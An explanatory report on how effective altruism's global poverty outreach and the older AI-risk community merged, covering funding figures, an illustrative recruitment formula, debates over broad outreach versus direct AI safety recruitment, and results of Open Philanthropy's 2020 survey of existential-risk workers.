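# Effective altruism, global poverty outreach and recruitment into AI safety

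## How effective altruism, global poverty work and existential-risk research came together

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. It took shape around 2010. Its members call a problem area a "cause", and the best-known cause at the start was global poverty, also called global health and development. Most outsiders who heard of the movement in its early years knew it as a way of giving to charities that fight malaria and other diseases in poor countries. Other causes include farm animal welfare, pandemics and risks from artificial intelligence. The movement's introduction, *What are the best ways to help others?*, treats disagreement about which cause matters most as normal.

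Much of the early AI safety field drew its staff and money from this movement. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic history of the field and its donors, distinguishes it from the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, transparency and the power of those who own the systems. AI safety researchers share these concerns but worry mostly about catastrophe.

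The catastrophe they have in mind is often an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A dictatorship that could never fall would count, even if everyone survived. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. The usual argument for it is that if humanity survives, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so a small change in the odds of survival could outweigh a large benefit to people alive now. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the reachable universe forgoes a hundred trillion potential lives. He concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed. Longtermists are often concerned about AI, but someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years doesn't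 need to be a longtermist to want it prevented.

### Two circles with little in common

The AI circle is the older one. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine more capable than people at any mental task. According to Campos and Schiff, the staff changed direction in 2005 after coming to think that such a machine might wipe out humanity. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in the mid-2000s to study existential risks of every kind. Members of the two groups had long argued on the same mailing lists about transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits. Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking then led to LessWrong, a shared blog whose readers came to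 call themselves rationalists.

These institutes were small. As late as August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put each one's yearly budget at about $1 million. Only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. They still had influence, none of which depended on charity for the poor. Yudkowsky, for example, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the Institute's main donor, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

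The poverty circle began with a 1972 philosophy paper in which Peter Singer argued that a person who walks past a drowning child to save their clothes does wrong, and that people in rich countries who decline to give to famine relief are in much the same position. He thought distance made no moral difference, though it made a psychological one. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld added a practical counterpart in 2007 when they started GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence of lives saved or improved per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities.

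The Singularity Institute was already working on AI when GiveWell opened. It was seven years old and had its own donors, readers and way of finding recruits. People often tell the history as one of poverty first and AI afterwards. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, describes effective altruism as having started with a heavy focus on global health and added catastrophic risks later. That seems a fair account of the movement's spending and public image, but it leaves out half of the people. Anyone who claims that poverty outreach built AI safety has to account for the Singularity Institute's earlier work.

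### How the circles joined

The movements first overlapped in their readership. In mid-2010 a contributor to LessWrong argued for giving generously and effectively, and late that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Karnofsky, who followed the site, believed that the topic had been rare there before. In 2011 MacAskill helped found 80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in a typical career, to work out which jobs do the most good. This extended the advice on doing good from donations to careers, which matters a great deal for a field like AI safety that was short of researchers before it was short of money.

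The same Oxford group then needed an umbrella name. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a history by a critic who admires the poverty work and regrets the turn to AI, says MacAskill complained by email in October 2011 that the current term, "do-gooder", was a bad one. After two months of polling, the group voted for "Centre for Effective Altruism" from 15 options. The phrase "effective altruism" came into wide use in 2013. People who had been reading about malaria nets or superintelligence now shared a name, and they soon had conferences to attend together.

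The third link was funding. The organisation that became the main funder of AI safety began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded to compare aid charities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna had a fortune to give away through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that, instead of hiring their own staff, they joined with GiveWell to set up a separate project. That project began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, it became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

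### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky ran that project, and his own views took eight years to change. He described them in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). In 2007, the year GiveWell opened, he met several people from the AI circle, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. He enjoyed discussing the subject and thought it deserved more serious attention. But he felt unqualified to judge it, and he gave most weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed it. The people also put him off, because he thought they were hard to work with and poor at running organisations. He was struck that the Institute's staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

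In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the topic off. He added that the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for a donor, but that he would attend its yearly conference.

Karnofsky (2012) posted his full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012 on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would read it. The Institute was trying to work out how to give a future AGI a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky argued that even if the best minds available had checked such a design and found it airtight, switching it on would still end in disaster more than 90% of the time, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages. He also argued that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool". Google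 Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who may ignore it. An "agent" would work out the best action and then carry it out. He thought nearly all software was a tool and saw no reason why AGI should be different.

He also criticised the organisation, saying that withholding money was probably better for its mission than giving. But in the same post he called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and promised to look into it further. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, read a draft and broadly accepted that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

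Karnofsky said he wrote it because GiveWell's audience kept asking him to evaluate the Institute. So by 2012, a fair number of people who wanted advice on aid charities also wanted to know about AI.

Karnofsky later changed his mind mostly for other reasons. GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and he began to meet people who worked in machine learning. He had assumed that experts had good arguments against the Institute's fears and had not bothered to state them. He now found that most had not thought about those fears, or did not want to look unserious by raising them. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky considered its message close to what the Institute had been saying for years without much success, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew wide praise, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and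 none of the critics Karnofsky read used his tool argument. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him. By his own account, his growing respect for effective altruists played a smaller part. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, but judged that his changing social circle had a relatively minor effect.

In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. By September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding both AI work and effective altruist groups. He added that the movement had sent donors and strong job candidates to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, so people and money did not move only towards AI.

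This is one man's recollection, written while he was directing the grants. A shared interest in doing good brought the idea of AI risk to his attention in 2007 and kept it there. But the idea's advocates, and their lack of standing among experts, were also a large part of why his team began investigating AI risk only in January 2014 and funding work on it only in 2015.

### Shared people, shared money, up to 2022

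Funding for AI work grew sharply once Open Philanthropy began to support it. By Campos and Schiff's count, Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, compared with those two budgets of $1 million a year in 2015. It funded fellowships, conferences, independent researchers and new institutes, and kept the older institutes going. Elon Musk also gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with AI risk, and companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind hired safety researchers with their own money.

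The events had also merged by then. In a January 2014 conversation with Karnofsky and Muehlhauser about existential risk, Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions came from the Effective Altruism Summit (Open Philanthropy, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, 2014). Some people also moved between the causes. Dario Amodei took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student, led safety work at OpenAI, and left after 2020 to start Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. Amodei has since distanced himself from the movement, and Karnofsky works at Anthropic. Amodei's history does not show that the pledge led to his career in AI, and most such biographies don't establish a causal link either.

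Effective altruism grew steadily until late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder was one of the movement's best-known donors. Some AI safety organisations have since distanced themselves from the effective altruism name.

### Where the money went

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI". eNCA published the interview as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), when Trump administration officials were attacking the movement over its warnings about AI. Robinson's claim about funding can be checked against two sets of estimates.

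| Year and donors | Total | Global health | AI and other catastrophic risks | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, whole movement | $416m | 44% | 22%, of which AI 10% | 80,000 Hours |
| 2025, whole movement | about $2bn | about 50% | about 30% | Moore |
| 2025, Coefficient Giving alone | about $1bn | about 35% | about 50% | Moore |
| 2025, all other donors | about $1bn | about 70% | about 10% | Moore |

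The 2019 row comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over three years, added GiveWell's other donors and guessed at the rest. It puts global health at $185 million and AI at $40 million. The later rows come from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo by a manager at Giving What We Can. Moore does not separate AI from pandemics and other global catastrophic risks (worldwide disasters, whether or not they threaten human survival), so AI's own share must be lower than the figures shown. However, several funders with an interest in AI did not report to Moore. Both sources describe their figures as rough.

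Robinson is right about the totals. Global health received more than four times as much as AI in 2019, and in 2025 it received about $1 billion, against roughly $600 million for all catastrophic risks combined. The claim looks weaker for the largest funder alone, which now gives more to catastrophic risks than to global health, and AI funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Health funding is growing too. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell says it expects its grants to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, with help from a $1 billion commitment by Coefficient Giving.

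Spending, however, is the wrong measure for a question about recruits. 80,000 Hours also looked at where the movement's most engaged members worked in 2019 and found that 18% of their work was on AI and 6% on global poverty, the reverse of the order for funding. The two findings are compatible because GiveWell brings in many donors who would not fund anything else, and distributing bed nets takes money but few effective altruists. AI safety spending goes mostly to people's time. A newcomer could therefore encounter a movement that spent mainly on global poverty and find that far more of its most committed members worked on AI.

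### What would count as help

The association with effective altruism helped AI safety if the field now has more people, or better ones, than it would have had otherwise. Without that association, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the LessWrong community would still have worried about AI, *Superintelligence* would probably still have found readers, and the field could have recruited under its own name.

A researcher who first came to a student meeting to hear about malaria and now works on AI is a gain only if they would not have entered the field some other way. Such a person is a counterfactual recruit. The association with effective altruism also kept people out, such as a machine-learning researcher who thought AI risk was a charity movement's hobby, or a government official who did not want the label on a CV. These people are much harder to count because surveys of a field don't reach those who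 never joined it. A count of recruits that omits them suffers from survivorship bias and would come out positive almost regardless of the truth. Ability matters as well as number, since a few research leaders or one well-placed funder can contribute more to a small field than a hundred junior staff. The net effect is the counterfactual recruits minus the people driven away, with each person weighted by what they contributed or would have contributed.

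## Why broad outreach might add recruits or drive them away

A student group that introduces people to effective altruism in general, perhaps starting with malaria nets, may bring some of them into AI safety, while the link between the two puts other people off. A simple formula sets the gain against the loss:

Net recruits = (people reached × share who move to AI safety × share of those who would not have come anyway) − (potential recruits who hear of the link × share it deters)

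Here, "potential recruits" means people who would have entered AI safety if they had never heard of the link. The table shows two cases with invented numbers.

| Invented numbers | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who move to AI safety | 3% | 3% |
| Share of those who would not have come anyway | 40% | 40% |
| Gain | 120 | 120 |
| Potential recruits who hear of the link | 2,000 | 2,000 |
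| Share deterred | 3% | 10% |
| Loss | 60 | 200 |
| Net recruits | +60 | −80 |

The two cases differ only in the share of people deterred, so that share determines whether outreach produces a net gain or loss of recruits. Outreach breaks even if it deters 6%, or 120 of the 2,000. In either case, an organiser would see the same 300 people working in AI safety and would never meet the 60 or 200 who were deterred.

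The share of recruits who would not have come anyway can also turn a net gain into a net loss, and it is just as hard to observe. If it were 15% in the positive case instead of 40%, the gain would fall to 45 and the net result to −15. Reaching more people raises the gain, but it also makes more people aware of the link. The formula also gives everyone equal weight, so the benefit in the positive case would disappear if each person deterred would have contributed twice as much as each recruit.

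The formula also compares broad outreach with doing nothing, but the organisers could have spent their time telling people about AI. Broad outreach can add recruits and still be the wrong choice if AI outreach would have added more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same effort spent on AI outreach would have reached only 1,500 people, but that 20% of them would have moved into the field and half of those would not have done so otherwise. AI outreach would then have added 150 recruits, compared with 60 from broad outreach.

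### Poverty as an easy first step

A newcomer can give to a proven, low-cost health charity without accepting any forecast about technology. Someone who has seen that one charity can do far more good than another may later compare work on malaria with work on AI in the same way. A person who finds AI risk absurd can join effective altruism to help fund malaria nets, then hear the arguments about AI over months from people they have come to trust.

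Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist part of the movement. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), Zabel argued for less outreach of this kind, but conceded that helping the global poor supplies likable ideas and success stories that make work on existential risk seem less weird.

This argument is nearly as old as the name "effective altruism". In *Giving what we can, 80,000 hours, and meta-charity*, MacAskill (2012) asked LessWrong readers to donate to both organisations. One reader, who thought existential risk mattered most, objected that most of the money they raised went to poverty and animals. 80,000 Hours replied that 34% of the members it had surveyed intended to give to existential risk reduction, and that a dollar given to the organisation should produce well over a dollar's worth of good for that cause alone.

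The survey covered 26 members, so 34% is about nine people, and they reported only their plans. Some of them may have worried about AI before they joined, in which case they don't count toward the gain.

Few people may take the second step, because much of the appeal of GiveWell's charities is the strength of the evidence behind them, and no comparable evidence exists for AI risk. People who joined because they were tired of speculative charity may be unusually hard to persuade.

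### What kind of person comes, and what keeps them

Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, made the fullest recent case for broad outreach in a 2025 memo to other leaders of the movement. 80,000 Hours had already made AI its focus. Writing in a personal capacity, Koehler wanted the web team to keep teaching effective altruism's ideas and sending people to its community, as a way to help the work on AI.

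The memo argues that nobody has a reliable way to make advanced AI turn out well, so people in the field must keep judging for themselves what helps and change course when they are wrong. Faster AI progress would leave them less time and less guidance. AI will also raise moral questions that common sense doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, and money, power and fashion will tempt people away from doing what is right. Koehler thinks effective altruism prepares people for this because its members constantly renegotiate what they should work on and think in openly moral terms.

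One objection is that people can behave well without talking about morality. Koehler replied that this works where long experience has already shaped people's instincts, but that nobody has experience of a world transformed by AI.

Ollie Base, replying to Zabel, argued for teaching the method along with the conclusion. If the movement had dropped its talk of evidence and expected value in the early 2010s and simply told people to donate because good charities are very effective, Base suggested, it might have taken much longer to notice AI at all. Jelle Donders added that someone committed to finding the most important problem will work on existential risk for as long as it is the most important, whereas someone recruited only to existential risk has no particular reason to switch if another problem becomes more important.

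All this assumes that newcomers learn to compare causes. Banerjee (2023) doubted this in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, after a year as president of Columbia University's group, where members mostly seemed to adopt AI safety from the people around them. One anonymous reader of Koehler's memo also thought that outreach teaches people little, and that it mostly finds people who already like such ideas and connects them with one another. If so, those people might also have come to AI safety through LessWrong or a machine learning course.

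MacAskill later reported a stronger claim, which he says others pressed on him. Even within AI safety, he writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), people with the movement's outlook tend to have far more impact than people without it. Many of his examples were confidential, so he quoted Caleb Parikh's list of 13 prominent figures whom Parikh considers at least close to the movement. The list includes Yudkowsky, who was working on AI more than ten years before the movement had a name, and Karnofsky, who first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007, also before it had one. Parikh counted people by their values, not by what they call themselves, and acknowledged that he knows a lot of effective altruists. Another reader pointed out that small institutes that take the movement's money and hire for its outlook will be full of its members. The list suggests that altruistic,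 analytical people do well in AI safety, but it is poor evidence that broad outreach brought them there.

Commitment is a separate benefit. Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* (2023), compares the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, whose rules and meetings help people who want to stop drinking do so. Alexander doubts that he would give much to charity without the 10% pledge, since there is always something else to spend the money on. Nick Laing made a similar point to Zabel. He thought warnings that everyone might die would get nods and perhaps some likes on Instagram, but that few people would devote their lives to a cause without a deeper philosophy behind it.

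Alexander grants that religions and political groups have their own ways of keeping people to their word. Professions can keep people by paying them. MacAskill puts a starting package for technical safety work at some employers at around $1 million a year, including shares, so AI safety no longer depends on altruism to keep its staff. But one reader of Koehler's memo argued that when a job pays that well, a few years spent in effective altruism beforehand, with a record of changing causes, are useful evidence that the applicant is not there for the money or the power.

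Another reader answered that the movement had become a talent programme for Anthropic, and that young members were afraid to disagree with its approach. A close community can keep people committed to a mistake, and its members find it harder to oppose companies where their friends work.

### The charge of bait and switch

The best-known argument against broad outreach is that it misleads people. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024) alleges that the movement's leaders cared about AI from the start but used poverty to raise money and attract recruits because they knew AI would confuse outsiders. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) makes a scholarly version of the charge.

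The poverty charities had their own founders and donors, and they have received more of the movement's money than AI has, so they were never just a front for AI safety recruitment. But MacAskill told potential donors in 2012 that growing the movement would help existential-risk work, and he expected many newcomers to change their minds.

Newcomers can feel misled even if nobody meant to mislead them. An organiser at the University of Bath described one such case in *Should EA introductions be more transparent about the state...* (2025). A member interested in conservation and plant biology went to the movement's student summit in London, found that about half the organisations there worked on AI, and came home wondering whether the community had much to offer her. The organiser realised that they would mention climate change and pandemics before AI when talking to passing students. A student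 quoted in *Bad omens in current community building* similarly complained that the introductory course seemed to invite free choice while pushing people in one direction.

The usual defence is that the movement promises to consider any cause but never promised to fund them all equally. One reader told the Bath organiser that if people compare causes honestly and most choose AI, the principle has worked. That is true, but the movement has already mostly settled on AI, and a newcomer like the botanist who hears only that it will consider any cause will form the wrong expectation. Zabel, who helped pay for this outreach, found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific.

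The Bath organiser's remedy is to tell people early, for instance by including funding figures in the introductory course. This would put some people off, which the organiser accepts because they tend to leave anyway, after investing more time. In the formula, candour lowers the number who stay to listen and raises the share of them who move to AI safety. It should also reduce the number deterred, because people who feel tricked may turn against AI safety even if a direct approach would have interested them.

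In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0* (2023), Freddie deBoer argues that the movement can't claim the idea that charity should be effective as its own, because everyone already agrees with it. Without that idea, he sees only odd fixations such as apocalyptic AI, and he thinks people could keep funding malaria nets without the philosophy. Scott Alexander replied that hardly anyone acts on the idea that everyone supposedly shares. When people tell him the movement should stick to mosquito nets, he asks whether they donate to them, and they almost never do. The people he knows who do worry about AI have often spent hours trying to choose between an AI charity and a malaria charity, and given to both.

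Alexander's anecdotes are a fair defence of the movement's sincerity, but they matter less for recruitment, because a sincere movement will still lose people if it looks deceptive.

### People the label keeps away

Some people would work on AI safety but dislike how effective altruists talk about ethics. Zabel worried that the movement seemed too utilitarian or philosophical to them, or didn't suit their tastes and way of life. They might seem to agree and then do something they found more exciting. Zabel had seen only hints of this, but someone inside the movement could expect to see little more.

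Broad outreach does the most harm if it drives away machine-learning researchers. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that safety techniques are useless until ordinary AI developers adopt them, so safety papers need to appear at the main machine-learning conferences and the subject must stop looking like "that weird idea coming from EA/rationalist folks". If that is right, the association with EA and rationalists hurts recruitment and also makes developers less likely to use the recruits' work.

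A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism team that supports local and student groups argued that the question of how to live a good life has attracted talented people whom AI safety would not have, and that AI safety has attracted others whom that question would not have. This is a good reason to run both kinds of outreach, but a weaker reason to connect them publicly, since the connection alone can put off a researcher who dislikes effective altruism's ethics.

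When a well-known member disgraces effective altruism, more potential recruits hear of its link to AI safety, and a larger share of them are likely to be put off. AI safety then loses recruits because of the conduct of people who may have had nothing to do with AI. The damage can also go the other way. Zabel noted that some members who work on poverty or animals feel that the focus on existential risk has hurt their reputations.

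MacAskill thinks effective altruists should stop worrying about controversy. In his view, they adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed, and it failed even as public relations. He argues that the movement will be controversial whatever it does, so more controversy would do it little harm, and its members may as well say what they think is true. This may be good advice for effective altruists, but an AI safety group that doesn't yet carry the label could still damage its reputation by taking it on.

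### Whether AI risk needs the detour

*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that longtermism isn't necessary to motivate most of the work its supporters consider urgent. Zabel went further and said effective altruism wasn't necessary either. In Zabel's view, it would be enough to tell people that they and their families might die because a small group was being reckless with technology.

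To test the idea, Zabel imagined that everyone working on existential risk woke up with no memory of how they got there and had to decide how best to recruit others. Zabel thought they would find it overcomplicated to start with charity, move on to the moral importance of the distant future, and only then bring up AI. That approach made more sense ten years earlier, when advanced AI seemed remote and few credible experts were worried.

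But when first writing this in 2022, Zabel knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had come through concern about existential risk alone. Zabel called this the best counterargument to the direct approach, though it seemed less true by 2023.

Another commenter on the EA Forum estimated how much a career in AI safety would improve a person's own chance of survival. The commenter assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI this century, a field that reduces that risk by a tenth, and one person who does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Across seven billion people, this saves 7,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone unborn, but it improves the person's own chance of survival by less than 20 minutes of moderate exercise would. On these numbers, the case for a career in AI safety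 depends on concern for other people but not on longtermism. Many people choose careers without such calculations, though, and an interesting, well-paid job needs no moral argument. Voters and officials can also support AI safety without giving up a career.

MacAskill worries that the direct route promotes a means without the goal behind it. In an EA Forum comment from around the time of his 2022 book on longtermism, he gave the example of telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because the same amount of meat requires many more of them. Similarly, people who learn how powerful AI could be, but care mainly about their own generation, might decide that the benefits are worth the risk and try to speed up its development. If AI progress slowed instead, recruits who had joined only because of the emergency might gradually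 leave.

Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, had similar misgivings when several organisations began to talk about global catastrophic risks instead of longtermism. Barnes expected the change to bring in more resources but do some harm to other long-term work and to the quality of the community's reasoning. These arguments are about what recruits will do after they arrive, while Zabel's case is mainly about how many arrive, so both could be right.

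### One movement or two

In an August 2023 reply to Banerjee's post, MacAskill proposed separating AI safety from effective altruism. He wrote that AI safety had become big enough that it should have its own movement. Global health and animal welfare already had movements independent of effective altruism, while AI safety was more homegrown and overlapped heavily with effective altruists and rationalists. His main concern was that AI safety would "end up eating" effective altruism. He thought this could happen in a local group because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

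A month later, Barnes, in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), drew the two communities as overlapping circles and suggested that their relationship had changed since about 2022, as AI safety grew. Barnes tentatively preferred that they grow away from each other, with AI safety expanding among machine-learning researchers and effective altruism expanding in other causes and as a general movement. Ideally, AI safety would become like global health, where effective altruists were already one group among many.

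Some members thought this was backwards. One replied to MacAskill that people who reach AI safety through the movement's principles belong in it, and that the movement deserves credit for seeing the problem early. Anton Leicht has a different objection, warning in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. Leicht has public campaigns such as PauseAI in mind, whereas most of what MacAskill wanted would require only a separate set of conferences and student groups.

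Koehler found each of the alternatives lacking. The rationalists care more about reasoning well than about doing good. The professional AI safety field, as Koehler sees it, is trying to look normal, which discourages moral argument. A new movement devoted to AI and open about its ethics might be better in theory, but it would take years to build and would probably fail.

Koehler and MacAskill have spent much of their careers on broad outreach, as has the Centre for Effective Altruism, so they are unlikely to think it useless. Zabel's team funded such outreach, so Zabel's case for shifting some effort away from it deserves some extra weight. But Zabel wanted only a medium-sized shift for a few years, and expected outreach through effective altruism to keep attracting good people.

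The disagreement is partly about timing. The Centre's staff member acknowledged that an effective altruism group adds less by attracting someone suited to AI safety where an AI safety group already operates. As AI safety gets its own courses and fellowships, more of the people who come through effective altruism would have joined the field anyway. AI is also in the news, so more potential recruits hear about its link to effective altruism. The same student group could therefore have increased recruitment in 2015 and reduce it now, even if its activities haven't changed.

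By 2025 MacAskill thought AI safety had largely separated from effective altruism, with AI safety groups displacing effective altruism groups on many campuses. He now wants effective altruists to take up neighbouring problems, such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. Technical safety has programmes that train new researchers, such as the MATS fellowship. But for many of the neighbouring problems he says the supply of recruits is "almost nonexistent", so a person who comes to them through effective altruism is much less likely to have come anyway than one who enters technical safety that way.

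## What people in existential-risk work say brought them there

Open Philanthropy made the fullest attempt to ask people who work in AI safety whether effective altruism brought them there, in a survey run between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for community building (the outreach and events that bring people into effective altruism), ran the survey with Claire Zabel to learn which kinds of outreach deserved more money. Rose (2021) reported the results in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, a series of seven posts.

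### Who answered

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey, and 217 answered. Rose and Zabel chose whom to invite by asking well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community building and a few other fields to recommend people who did, or might do, work that Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered a priority. Many respondents worked on AI risk or planned to, but others had chosen biosecurity or community building, and many had not decided. The results therefore describe existential-risk work in general, with no separate figures for AI safety.

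As a rough test of someone's promise, the advisers were to imagine that person being barred from the field for life and ask whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it. They also looked for people whose careers had come to seem much more valuable since mid-2017.

Invitees were also supposed to know effective altruism and its neighbouring communities well enough, or have close enough ties to someone in them, that a long and personal questionnaire would not seem strange. A machine-learning researcher who worked on safety but had no such ties was unlikely to be invited. This raises the share of respondents who credit effective altruism, by an amount that can't be determined from the answers.

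Of the respondents, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. They were far more engaged in effective altruism than people who take the movement's open community survey. The median respondent first heard of its ideas, or related ones, in 2015, at age 20. Advisers typically noticed these people two to four years later, so Rose thinks most of the influence the respondents described happened between 2015 and 2018. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full-time on AI risk at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, so the survey mostly shows how people entered the field when it was tiny.

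Open Philanthropy then gave each respondent a weight, its guess at how much good their career would do from a longtermist point of view. Two people with a weight of 50 counted for as much as one with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100, and a few were much higher. This was an attempt to count recruits by what they contribute, though it depended on the judgement of one funder and its advisers. Rose called the weights guesses and noted that they favoured people who had been around long enough to do something impressive. Leaving out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights made little difference to the main results.

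### Four ways to measure influence

Rose calculated four measures, two from open questions and two from a list.

The open questions asked respondents to think back to their teens and write down whatever had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. Respondents then picked the four factors that mattered most. The first measure is an item's share of the 867 factors picked. The second is the share of respondents who mentioned the item anywhere in their open answers, however briefly.

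The list had 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, all with some connection to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. Respondents rated how each had affected them, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points:

| Rating | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped a lot | +10 |
| Helped | +3 |
| Slightly helped | +1 |
| Slightly hindered | −1 |
| Hindered | −3 |
| Hindered a lot | −10 |

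When respondents chose more than one rating for the same item, Rose took the average. Someone who said that an organisation had slightly hindered them and also helped them gave it (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. If that person had a weight of 50, the organisation got 50 points in the weighted version. The third measure is an item's share of all the points. For the fourth, respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most, and Rose calculated each item's share of those choices.

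The scale is subjective, since it counts one person who was "helped a lot" as much as ten who were slightly helped. Rose found no good reason to prefer any of the four measures and suggested weighting them about equally.

### What the respondents credited

About 45–50% of the top factors had a clear connection to effective altruism or adjacent ideas. The rest were things like a supportive family, medical school or "my mom". This is a large share given that respondents could have named anything, although they knew what the survey was about.

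However, "adjacent ideas" is a broad category. Open Philanthropy's definition includes longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and the rationalists' thinking about how to improve the world. A student who read Bostrom and went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute without ever thinking about charity would count toward the 45–50%. The figure can't show how much of this influence would have been missing if AI safety had developed separately from effective altruism.

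Seven items scored well on most measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (mostly because of its conferences), local and student groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, scored well on some measures and worse on others. OpenAI's high scores came from its employees, who tended to credit their employer and whose answers tended to get high weights.

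The best items got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times the influence of the rest. Rose also divided up the credit among the top factors that named a specific person or an item on the list. Organisations got about 40%, particular people about 30% (through conversations, advice and introductions), books and other writing 15%, and groups and forums 10%.

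The influence of groups was more concentrated. Respondents mentioned 66 of them, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the points for groups, or 53% after weighting. These four were older than many of the others, so they had had more time to influence people. All university groups together received 64%, or 76% after weighting. Open Philanthropy noted that a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some of them said that organising drew them further in. But people who volunteer to run a student group are often already committed, and might have entered the field even if their university had not had one.

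Rose classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it, and these drew negative reactions more often than the others. There were exceptions, including the least popular item, which Rose didn't name but which was outside the rationalist set. Only 17% of the respondents who had any feelings about it had positive ones. Reported harm was rare overall, with negative ratings making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few items.

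These reactions come from people who stayed, but if even committed longtermists often disliked the rationalist side, it may have put off some outsiders as well. AI safety would have had that problem even without its association with the poverty charities, since Yudkowsky's work on AI came first.

### Poverty first or AI first

The published results don't let us sort respondents by whether they first came for global poverty or for AI, but we can roughly sort their influences. Singer's writings, GiveWell and Giving What We Can belong mostly on the poverty side, though some respondents had read Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and LessWrong belong on the AI side. 80,000 Hours, the conferences and the student groups promoted both causes and include some of the most influential items, so much of the credit can't be assigned to either.

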